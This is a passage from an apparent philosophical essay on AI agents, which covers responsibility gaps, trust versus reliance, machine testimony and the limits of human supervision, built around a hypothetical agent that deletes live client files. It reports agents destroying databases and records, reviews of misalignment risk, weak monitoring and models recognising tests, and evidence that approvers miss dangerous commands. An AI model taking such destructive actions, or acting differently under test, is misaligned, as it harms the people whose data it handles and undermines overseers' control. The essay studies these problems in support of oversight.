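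Here, a machine's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it does things that its supervisor would be very unlikely to choose, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in the loop, and *n* the number of members. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can predict certain results of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability requirement, no member's share of responsibility can be above 1 − *a*, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

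For example, in a loop of one manager and two agents, the limit is two-thirds. If *a* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so together they bear at most 0.9, and at least 0.1 belongs to nobody. Better logs or an oversight board would not close this gap unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

Few real deployments seem to fit these conditions. The office has no loop, because the manager sent one instruction and the agent did not react to anything she did next. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the theorem does not apply to such one-way arrangements at any level of autonomy. Their hospital example has a loop of three with an autonomy of 0.175, far below the limit, and their financial trading example reaches 0.621, also below it. They get a case above the limit only by raising the trading agents' autonomy to 0.7. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly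 generated groups, which shows that the calculations are consistent but does not measure how autonomous any working system is.

Coding agents that respond to a reviewer's comments do form loops. These loops often have only two members, in which case the limit is one-half. To exceed it, an agent would have to spend more than half its time doing things its supervisor would be very unlikely to choose, and most companies would presumably stop using such an agent.

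The requirements themselves are a bigger problem. Suppose a man loads one of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee only a one-in-six chance of the death, so the foreseeability requirement limits him to a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else was involved, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Almost everyone would hold him fully responsible, and there is no AI in the example. The requirement wrongly equates how much a person is to blame for risking a harm with how likely the harm was.

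The proof also leaves out the developer. It takes each agent's behaviour as given and looks only at what the members of the loop do from then on, so it treats the company that determined that behaviour as having had no effect on the result. The machines in the loop can bear shares of responsibility, which makes little sense for systems that nobody can properly blame. The completeness requirement assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided, which Kiener and Zimmerman reject. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if people can hold the group responsible as a whole. The theorem is perhaps best read as a warning about requiring responsibility for every harm to be divided into individual percentages.

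Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, take nearly the opposite view. They call a place where responsibility is lost an "ethics sink", and they argue that ethics sinks in public offices come from choices in the design of the technology and the institution. They propose that a public body should keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, ensure staff can check whether the AI is working properly, and introduce it only where it does not weaken the body's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. This proposal seems more useful than the theorem for most offices. But a government department has a chain of command that leads up to elected politicians, and no such chain connects the manager to the developer, which is a separate company. A contract between the companies would have to establish accountability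 instead.

### Keeping records before anything goes wrong

Any division of responsibility needs evidence. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose that everyone who builds or runs an agent should keep records of how much each party contributed to a harm and what each party knew or should have known beforehand. They judge that knowledge by what a reasonably informed person in the same role would have foreseen, so that nobody can escape responsibility by staying ignorant. Each party would also write down its duties in advance, in what they call a "responsibility envelope".

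They define a party's contribution as the probability of the harm minus what that probability would have been without the party's decisions. Suppose an order like the manager's leads to the loss of live records 40% of the time. If an approval step would have cut this to 5%, the developer's contribution is 35 percentage points. If a clearer instruction would have cut it to 10%, the manager's contribution is 30 points. If both could have foreseen the loss, the developer and the manager bear responsibility in the ratio of 7 to 6. Any responsibility that does not go to individual parties goes to institutions that failed to prevent or absorb the harm when they could have, for example through standards or compensation schemes. The formula does not determine how large that remainder should be.

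The formula also goes wrong when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. In another of Kiener's examples, Carol's software and Dan's settings would each have made the car crash without the other. Removing either one leaves the probability of a crash unchanged, so the formula gives Carol and Dan each a contribution of zero. Kiener's view that both are fully answerable is much more plausible.

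In an example from Hu and colleagues, a monitor follows an agent through a task on the web and flags a badly chosen search query and, later, a move to an outside search engine. They assign responsibility for the query to the developer of an add-on, who had not specified where it should search, and for the move to the platform's operator, who had not restricted the agent's navigation. The user bears almost no responsibility unless she authorised the step or knew the risk. The record shows that the agent left the site, but somebody must decide separately whether the operator had a duty to keep it there. In their experiments, monitors did much better than chance at predicting from an agent's early steps which runs would fail. Such predictions could help people stop an agent in time, but they do not measure how much each company contributed to a failure.

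They expect objections about cost, and reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the expense of keeping records would. They answer the worry that people will disagree about how to weigh different duties by saying that it is better to disagree openly. Both replies are reasonable, and even a simple record would help the office a great deal. It could show that the agent treated anything unopened for two years as "old". It could also show whether somebody at the company had switched off an approval step that came with the product, which would move much of the blame from the developer to the company.

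### Dividing responsibility for the client files

The theorem does not apply to the office, but the other approaches each give an answer about the deleted records.

| Approach | Manager (user) | Her company (deployer) | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyholm's collaboration | Responsible if she was the agent's supervisor | Responsible if watching the agent was its job | Responsible if it monitored and updated the agent to suit its own preferences |
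| Köhler's instrument use | Responsible if she ignored a risk she should have known about | Responsible if it gave the agent too much access or its staff too little training | Responsible if its testing, controls or warnings were inadequate |
| Kiener's strict answerability | Owes an account of her instruction, even if she was careful | Owes an account of the access it gave | Owes an account of how the agent chooses files |
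| Hu and colleagues' provenance | A share based on how much her wording raised the risk, if she could foresee the loss | A share based on how much its set-up raised the risk, on the same condition | A share based on how much its design raised the risk, on the same condition |

Suppose the product had no approval step, its manual warned of permanent deletion, and the company gave the product to staff without reading the manual or making regular backups. Nyholm's approach would start with the manager, because she gave the order and could have stopped the agent. This seems unfair, since she had less power over the risk than anyone else. Köhler's approach puts most of the blame on the developer and the company. The developer could have prevented such losses in every office that bought the product, and a warning in a manual is a poor substitute for an approval step. The company could have protected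 itself with backups, whereas the manager's vague wording was a small fault at most.

The clients still don't know whom to call, and here Kiener's approach is more helpful. All three parties owe them an explanation, but the company should answer first because the clients gave it their records and it can question both the manager and the developer. If it learns that a recent update changed how the agent interprets "old", the developer bears more of the blame, but the company still has to explain to each client what happened to their file.

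## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

In 1986, the moral philosopher Annette Baier separated trust from mere reliance by the difference between being betrayed, as by a friend who lies, and being disappointed, as by a hammer that breaks. Many later accounts start from this distinction. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) gives Richard Holton's version, in which trusting someone means relying on her and being ready to feel betrayed if she lets you down. In this sense, a client whose file has vanished can say that he trusted the company, but it is less clear that the manager trusted the file agent, or that she could have.

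Relying heavily on someone does not by itself amount to trusting them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares Stan, a burglar, with Brendan, a patient. Stan has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan for next Monday depends on her doing it again. Brendan, who is in pain, goes to the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Jane does Stan no wrong if she stays in bed with a cold and his plan fails, but Brendan has a real grievance if his doctor does not bother to examine him.

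The test also can't be whether people actually feel betrayed, since some drivers swear at their cars. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, ask what it could even mean for a car to betray someone. To apply the test to the file agent, we need an account of when feeling betrayed is fitting.

### Goodwill, interest and commitment

Baier holds that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, so relying on someone's habits or fear of punishment is not enough. Karen Jones adds that the truster expects the other person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. A clerk who keeps a file because he remembers how worried the client sounded on the phone shows this kind of goodwill.

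If the file agent has no experiences, it has no good will toward anyone. A later agent might consistently give weight to someone's interests, as it might to a promise, but Baier would probably count that as a dependable habit rather than good will.

Russell Hardin's account of trust is based on interests rather than goodwill. In his view, when we trust someone, we believe that they take our interests into account because they are ours. He said that he might rely heavily on "a fully programmed automaton" but would not trust it in the usual sense, even if it were programmed to discover and try to serve his interests.

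The file agent is not quite "fully programmed", since no programmer chose the two-year cutoff. But that does not make it something the manager can trust on Hardin's account, because it has no interests of its own that could include hers. A clerk looks after the files partly because he wants to keep his job. The agent has no such motive, but its developer wants to keep the manager as a customer. Hardin's account therefore suggests that the manager can trust the developer, though perhaps only as far as the developer needs her business.

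In "Trust, Distrust and Commitment" (2014), Katherine Hawley holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to keep it. Her account does not refer to motives. Suppose a colleague makes coffee every day at ten. The others may come to rely on this, but she does not betray them if she stops one morning, even if she had been making it out of kindness. They would have grounds for complaint if she had promised to make it.

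A file agent can write "I will keep anything still in use," which makes commitment look easier for a machine than goodwill, but it is hard to see what obligation those words could give the agent if nobody can properly blame it. When a clerk writes them, he takes on an obligation, and the office can blame him for breaking it. Companies, however, can make commitments through their advertising. When Jer Crane of PocketOS complained that the safeguards his vendors advertised did not exist, he was accusing companies of breaking their commitments, which on Hawley's account is an accusation of betrayal.

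On Hawley's account, distrusting someone means believing that she has a commitment but not relying on her to keep it. A manager who keeps the agent away from live records therefore doesn't distrust it if she doesn't believe it has commitments, just as she doesn't distrust a rotten ladder that she refuses to climb.

### The argument that trusting AI is a category mistake

The file agent is the wrong kind of thing to trust on all three accounts. Mark Ryan generalises the point in "In AI We Trust" (2020) and sorts theories of trust into three groups. Affective theories require the trusted party to have something like goodwill, which AI lacks because it has no emotions. Normative theories require that others can hold the trusted party responsible, and they cannot hold AI responsible. Rational theories require only that the truster has good grounds to predict what the trusted party will do. AI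 can meet that condition, but Ryan thinks this kind of trust is just reliance.

Hatherley reaches the same conclusion about medicine. He argues that AI cannot have the right motives because it has none. He also argues that when a patient trusts a doctor to do something, and she knows of that trust and is competent to do it, she has an obligation to try. Only something that deserves blame when it fails can have such an obligation. If a program misses a fatal illness, people blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, so trusting the program creates obligations for them and not for the program. In his view, people can trust AI only as they "trust" the sun to rise. He would replace the European Union's phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

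Hatherley thinks patients could lose something important if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis. As long as doctors use AI as an instrument, like a stethoscope, patients rely on the instrument but trust the doctor who interprets it. If the AI is better at diagnosis than the doctor, the doctor ought to follow its conclusion, and patients then depend on something they cannot trust.

This is partly right, but Brendan can still trust the doctor to decide whether the program suits his case, to notice that he has left out a symptom, and to answer for her decision to follow the program. Patients already trust doctors who follow laboratory results that the doctors could not produce themselves. The loss would be much greater if the hospital forbade her to depart from the program's output, but then the hospital's policy, not the program, would have taken away her judgement.

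The comparison with the sun is weaker because the sun has no job that it could do badly by failing to rise. The file agent does have a job, and people can say, without blaming it, that it did the job badly. Their expectations of it can therefore be stronger than a prediction but weaker than a demand on a person.

### Trust as no longer checking

C. Thi Nguyen's "Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude", which Kearns draws on, starts with different examples, such as a climber who inspects her rope in the morning and then puts her weight on it all day without thinking about it. People treat the phone that stores their appointments the same way. Nguyen holds that to trust something in this sense is to stop questioning whether it will do its part. We have to trust many things this way because nobody has time to check them all.

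On this account, the manager trusted the agent because she gave it the instruction and turned to other work without asking for a list. A colleague who used the same agent but read every list before approving it would have relied on it without trusting it. On the goodwill accounts, neither woman trusted the agent, so those accounts do not draw this distinction, even though it determined whether anyone would notice the mistake.

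Nguyen can also explain why a phone's failure may feel like more than a disappointment. When someone has made a device part of how she remembers and plans, its failure can feel like being let down by part of her own mind. The feeling makes sense even though the phone meant her no harm.

Defenders of the older accounts can use Stan, the burglar, as a counterexample to Nguyen's. After enough Mondays, Stan may stop wondering whether Jane will leave, and Nguyen's account seems to imply that he then trusts her to go out. This would be a problem if there were only one kind of trust, but Nguyen does not claim to cover every kind. Stan has the unquestioning attitude towards Jane's routine but expects nothing from her as a person. If "trust" can mean either that attitude or expecting something from someone as a person, Ryan and Hatherley are right that the second does not fit a machine, but the first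 clearly fits.

Kearns adds that trust depends on the context as well as the task. In his example, he lent his car to a friend who had just passed a driving test in a quiet suburb, and the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still let him drive alone near home, but not in the city. The manager could reasonably stop checking the agent's work when it sorts copies but keep checking when it deletes originals. Paaßen and colleagues likewise think it can be right to trust and distrust the same system, for instance to trust it on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it on others.

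### Trustworthiness as doing what a thing is for

In "Trustworthy artificial intelligence" (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp defend the phrase "trustworthy AI", which Hatherley wants to drop. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its function, in the sense that a heart ought to pump blood. A weak heart fails at its function even though no one blames it. They think this explains why policy documents so often list safety, justice and explainability as marks of trustworthy AI, since a system usually needs these properties to do its job properly.

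The comparison with the sun leaves this out. The file agent's function is harder to identify. The agent performed well if its function was to remove whatever met a reasonable reading of the instruction, but it failed badly if its function was to help the office keep its records in order. The developer may have designed it for the first purpose and advertised it for the second.

Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that uses a program to estimate people's risk of illness and raises some customers' premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified the program, but a customer may still be right to distrust it, because the insurer makes more money when the estimates are too high and she cannot see how the program works. The program's function is clear, and it may fulfil that function exactly, but the function is to serve the insurer. Simion and Kelp could answer that an unjust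 program violates an obligation, but the customer has reason to distrust the program even if she finds no injustice in the scores.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study from Google DeepMind by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and many colleagues, uses "trust" broadly enough to cover the insurer's case. It considers whether an assistant is competent, meaning it can do what its user needs, and whether it is aligned, meaning it acts in line with the user's interests and values. The insurer's program may be competent, but it is not aligned with the customer. The study also considers whether the assistant's developer is competent and aligned.

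The broad usage matches how most people already talk, and it directs attention to whose interests a system serves. But the word "trust" keeps its older meaning too, so a user who hears that she can trust an assistant may expect it to care about her, and companies that sell assistants benefit if she does. Paaßen and colleagues report that some critics consider "trustworthy AI" a marketing ploy, and they themselves worry that the phrase encourages people to think of AI as human. People seem more likely to make this mistake about a program that chats in friendly English than about a climbing rope.

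### The testimony gap

The file agent also told the manager things. Suppose it finished with the message "I have removed only files that are no longer in use." If a clerk had written this, she could have repeated it to a worried client on the clerk's word. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that she cannot do the same with the agent's message. Their reasoning extends the argument about responsibility from what machines do to what they say:

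1. To assert something is to act. The speaker takes responsibility for the claim and undertakes to defend it with reasons if someone challenges it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output is not in itself a reason to believe or do anything. It becomes one only when a person vouches for it.

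The philosopher Robert Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and says the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child does not really mean it, because she does not grasp what follows from it. Brandom also imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, but only because the squawks coincide with red things. The parrot works like a measuring instrument. When a person says that something is red, others can use the statement itself as a premise and hold the speaker to its consequences, such as that the thing is not green.

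Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks. They grant that ChatGPT could report that a red thing cannot be green, but object that it cannot stop at a red light. That objection is weaker now that AI systems drive cars and run commands. But they also say that nobody can hold the machine responsible if it fails to stop, and it is still true that nobody can hold the file agent responsible when it fails.

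Thermometers are a good test of the fourth step. If a thermometer shows 40 degrees, a parent has an excellent reason to believe that her child has a fever, although the thermometer asserts nothing. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that the parent is really relying on the people who vouched for it, namely the manufacturer who calibrated it and the pharmacist who sold it. They think people overlook the testimony gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the device in advance.

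It is too strong to conclude that a machine's outputs are worthless as evidence until a person accepts responsibility for them. Suppose a castaway finds an unmarked thermometer that nobody has vouched for. She marks its levels in melting ice and boiling water, then uses it to tell whether her companion has a fever. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that she vouches for it herself, since they allow that a person may form beliefs from a machine after observing that it tracks something. But her tests seem to give her the reason to believe its readings, and her willingness to take responsibility adds nothing to that reason. Similarly, a tree's rings are evidence of its age even if nobody will answer for them.

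A machine's statements are evidence in the same way an instrument's readings are, so their value depends on how well someone has tested the machine for that use. A thermometer produces only one number, so two tests can show a lot about its accuracy. But an AI agent that manages files can write a sentence about anything, and its accuracy about invoices is little evidence that it can correctly identify which clients are in the middle of a lawsuit.

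The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citations, and they seem to have mistaken its answer for the kind of evidence a colleague's assurance provides. A colleague who says "Yes, I'm sure" stakes her reputation on the answer, so she has a reason to check. ChatGPT's confirmation was more output from the same system that had produced the citations.

Sparrow and Flenady also use the gap to re-examine autonomous weapons. If soldiers routinely attack everything on a target list supplied by an AI system, the machine's "testimony" determines who dies, even though a system that only supplies a list may seem safer than one that fires. The same could happen with an approval step for the file agent. If the agent shows the manager 4,000 file names and she clicks "approve", she has vouched for a list she cannot check in an afternoon.

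A person can vouch for a machine without fully explaining how it works. Sparrow and Flenady think it can be enough that her peers regard her as a sound judge and she has watched it perform reliably over time. Other people must also be able to assess how an institution uses the results. If a police force makes arrests based on a program's predictions, engineers can testify that the program is accurate, but the affected community can still dispute whether the arrests are justified. Anyone who vouches for a machine remains answerable if its output is wrong and can't use "the machine said so" as a defence, which is unfair to people who had no means of checking.

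### Trusting the people behind the system

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that people can rely on machines only insofar as they trust each other. Baier's and Hawley's accounts of trust support this view, since the developer's staff can have goodwill, the developer can make commitments, and a customer can sensibly feel betrayed if either proves false. Likewise, the insurer's customer seems to distrust the insurer more than its program.

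Trusting the developer does not fully replace judging the product. An honest developer can promise to test its agent thoroughly and report what it finds, but it cannot promise that the agent will never misread the word "old". The manager also has few ways to tell whether the developer deserves her trust. She could read what it publishes, or rely on outsiders who have seen more.

Anthropic's Claude models were involved in both the PocketOS and the Baude deletions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "misalignment", meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Such harm is far more serious than the loss of client files, but outsiders have the same difficulty judging the company's word. The report claims, for example, that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", but outsiders cannot fully check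 its argument because the public version omits some of the evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version.

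Anyone can check whether the published claims support the conclusion and whether the company admits weaknesses. Anthropic does admit some, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. But a member of the public could not have discovered that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse. METR could, although it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it had to take the company's description of its own systems largely on trust. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It did not do so or redact anything, which counts in its favour, but readers have to take METR's word for this too.

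The *Risk Report* also contains another unusual source besides the internal version, Claude's review of the risk assessment. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, this review is not testimony about Anthropic at all. Even on the weaker view, its value depends on whether someone has shown that Claude can find faults in such assessments, including faults that reflect badly on Claude.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in certain categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

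Giving the evaluator more access did not give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have to decide who is right about the threshold largely by whose judgement they trust.

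Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should need less trust than this. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that other scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, which they could assess for themselves if they saw the evidence. Published evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies that give them access. This aim seems right, though some secrets are dangerous to publish. Where evidence must stay secret, having a second evaluator examine it independently would help, since two evaluators are less likely to share an error of judgement than one is to make it.

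### What depends on the choice of account

Most of what the manager should do before she hands over the files is the same under each account of trust. She should look for evidence that the agent does this kind of job well, and get the developer's promises in writing. She needs more evidence when she has more to lose or is less able to detect mistakes.

The accounts differ more about what she should consider. On Nguyen's account, she can be careless in deciding to stop checking, even if she never thought of the agent as a colleague. Simion and Kelp's account implies that she should ask what the agent is for, and the Google DeepMind study implies that she should ask whose interests it serves. On Baier's account, she should also notice when friendly wording leads her to expect consideration that the agent cannot give.

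The choice matters again when she decides whether to extend more trust than the evidence supports, which can be wise with people. Holton describes shopkeepers who hire former petty criminals, without proof of their reliability, to draw them back into the moral community. Parents lend a teenager the car partly because they hope being trusted will make her more careful. This works because the trusted person can value the trust and want to deserve it. Giving the file agent access to more records than its results justify would only expose more records to the same mistakes.

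The difference between trust and reliance also matters after a failure. A friend who has lied can begin to repair the damage by apologising, because an apology can show that she understands the wrong and cares about it. Claude's apology gave Baude no such reason to use Claude again. A changed permission, a working backup and a successful test on copies would give him one. He could reasonably want an apology from the developer as well.

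## When human supervision cannot match the machine

After an AI agent wrongly deletes records, a company will often ask a manager to approve the agent's future actions. The manager then sees each deletion before it happens, and clients know whom to ask about it. But her approval protects the records only if she can tell a bad deletion from a good one in the time she has.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist and think people should worry instead about control gaps, where a system's power to affect others exceeds the moral control that should govern it. A hammer needs no moral control of its own because the carpenter directs it, and she can respond to moral reasons. An AI agent that manages files also lacks moral control, but it can erase a client's history while the manager is away.

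How much moral control a system should have depends on the risk it poses. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare a drunk driver who crashes with a sober one who crashes because the sun was in her eyes. The crashes may be equally terrible, but only the drunk driver exposed other people to an unacceptable risk. On their account, an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its kind. The gap can exist for months before anyone notices. If it was too risky to let the file agent delete live records, the gap existed even on days when the agent happened to delete the right ones.

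They add that the limit may be stricter for machines than for people, since we forgive some flaws as part of being human. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk could therefore still have a control gap. They don't say how to decide what risk is acceptable, which is the hardest part. But the office can at least ask that question before anything goes wrong, unlike the question of who is to blame.

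Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that a machine's "enablers", such as its designers, manufacturers and regulators, have a duty to close its control gaps. They describe four ways to do this.

The most ambitious response is to turn the machine into a moral agent. Nobody knows how to do this for the file agent, and it would not guarantee good behaviour, since moral agents can be weak-willed or malicious. Christian List suggests a condition that is easier to meet: AI systems may operate in high-stakes settings if they, or at least their legal representatives, can be held responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this may settle whom to blame but leaves the shortfall in control. The same objection applies to an office that only names a supervisor for its agent.

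The second way is meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in a 2018 paper. The machine and its operator together should respond to moral reasons, which the machine can't do alone. Besides watching the machine, the operator has to understand how it works and how she can change what it does. It must also be possible to trace the machine's actions back to a person who knows she has this role. In the office, the manager would need to know that the agent treats "old" as "unopened", know which clients have unfinished business, and be able to take a name off the list before the agent deletes anything.

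Safety engineering, the third way, makes the machine less dangerous, so it needs less moral control. Some barriers, such as software that limits how much money an employee can risk, prevent accidents. Others, such as a backup generator, limit the damage. The office could refuse the agent permission to delete originals, and could also keep daily copies in case the agent deletes an original anyway.

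The fourth way, social control, changes where the machine operates and the rules it operates under. For instance, regulators can keep drones away from built-up areas, and an office can forbid its staff to use agents on live client records.

Of these four, only meaningful human control depends on a person noticing a problem in time. It is also very common, at least nominally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface had a human in the loop in some way.

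### How supervisors fall behind

A human supervisor can be too slow to stop a machine. At PocketOS, the command that destroyed the database took nine seconds, so a supervisor could have stopped it only if it had needed her approval first. The longest stretches that agents work alone are also growing. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical stretch lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A supervisor who checks only at the end of such a stretch can find out what happened but may not be able to undo it.

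A supervisor can also have too much to check. If the agent proposes to delete 4,000 files, the manager needs about five and a half hours to spend five seconds on each name, and five seconds is too short to find out whether a client is in the middle of a lawsuit. Checking a random sample would be faster, but if five of the 4,000 files are still in use, a sample of 100 has only about a 12% chance of including any of them.

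Opacity makes a large volume of files harder to review. The manager cannot tell from a file name why the agent counted the file as old. If the screen also showed "unopened for two years", she might see at once that the rule was wrong, without having to read the list. This kind of opacity comes from the design of the screen, and a developer can fix it without understanding everything that happens inside the model.

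Some errors are also hard to catch because people don't expect them. The manager knows the kinds of mistakes a tired clerk makes, such as skipping a page or confusing two clients called Wilson, so she knows where to look. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT invented court decisions. A senior lawyer reviewing a junior's brief usually checks whether he has misread a case, but may not think to check whether the case exists.

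Reviewers also lose attention, probably faster when the agent makes few mistakes. Finding a mistake on every page gives a reviewer a reason to keep reading. After approving 200 harmless deletions in a row, though, she has learnt that reading them is a waste of time, and the next one looks the same. Making errors rarer may therefore make the remaining ones more likely to be missed.

### What a check is worth

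Whether weak supervision matters depends on how serious the errors are. Suppose that each task the agent does correctly saves the manager *G* = 30 minutes, while each error takes her *L* = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, to fix by restoring records and telephoning clients. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and nobody checks its work, she saves an average of *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* minutes per task. She saves time only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is 1,200/1,230, or about 97.6%.

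An agent that is right 95% of the time therefore isn't good enough to use unchecked. Over 100 tasks it saves 2,850 minutes and loses 6,000, an average loss of 31.5 minutes per task. The manager may take a while to discover this, because there is about a 60% chance that her first ten tasks all go well, which would save her five hours.

Now suppose she spends 10 minutes checking each task. For simplicity, assume that an error she catches adds no time beyond the check and saves none. The table shows the averages per task in minutes. The last row covers an office with good backups and no check.

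| Arrangement, with a 5% error rate | Saved by correct tasks | Lost to missed errors | Spent on checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 28.5 | 60 | 0 | −31.5 |
| Check that catches 90% of errors | 28.5 | 6 | 10 | +12.5 |
| Check that catches 13.6% of errors | 28.5 | 51.8 | 10 | −33.3 |
| No check, but backups cut the cost of an error to 60 minutes | 28.5 | 3 | 0 | +25.5 |

A good check makes the agent worth using, but a poor one is worse than none because it takes 10 minutes and prevents less than 10 minutes of loss. With these numbers, a check has to catch at least a sixth of the errors to save as much time as it takes, and about 69% of them to make the agent worth using. Backups do better than the good check because they work whether or not the manager is attentive, but they don't help with irreversible mistakes, such as sending one client's file to another.

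The calculation counts only the manager's time. If a lost record ruins a client's court case, the error does much more harm than the loss of 20 hours, and the client never agreed to the risk. An arrangement that saves the office time on average can still have a control gap, because it can pose an unacceptable risk to other people.

### What people do with approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve its actions one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfectly careful reviewer would approve all the safe ones.

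Anthropic therefore tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In the office example, the 10-minute check would barely be worth making at the 17% rate. At the 5% rate, it would bring the average loss to 38.5 minutes per task.

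The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. People guarding their own company's database would probably read the prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify a product change that removes most of the prompts. The exact percentage may not apply elsewhere. The decline over a session is easier to believe, because it fits many people's experience of clicking through warnings.

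Many users had already stopped reviewing commands one by one. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, though not that they are good at spotting dangerous ones, since some rejections were presumably about taste rather than safety. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and they are about what the user wants, which she has an opinion about. The manager might likewise approve 4,000 deletions without thinking but object to a plan that began "I will treat any file unopened for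 two years as old."

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though most people in an experiment missed the danger. A rare and obviously important decision is easier to take seriously than the fiftieth prompt in an afternoon.

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving each step.

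That would be a sensible way to supervise, but the evidence for it is limited. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Not all interruptions caught mistakes, either. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who dislike the product also tend to leave long before their 750th session. Watching for problems works only when they develop slowly enough to interrupt, and a nine-second deletion is too fast.

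The study also found that people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps if it asks at the right moments, but an agent may not, as when the file agent never asked what "old" meant. The findings are limited because Claude itself made many of the classifications and all the data come from one company's products.

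### Experts who lean on the machine

Programmers who click through prompts may just be bored. Doctors making a diagnosis have stronger reasons to think carefully, but a wrong suggestion from an automated system can mislead them too. Researchers call the tendency to rely too much on such suggestions automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with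 the unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the flawed set contained errors for only three cases, the effect on those cases was presumably larger.

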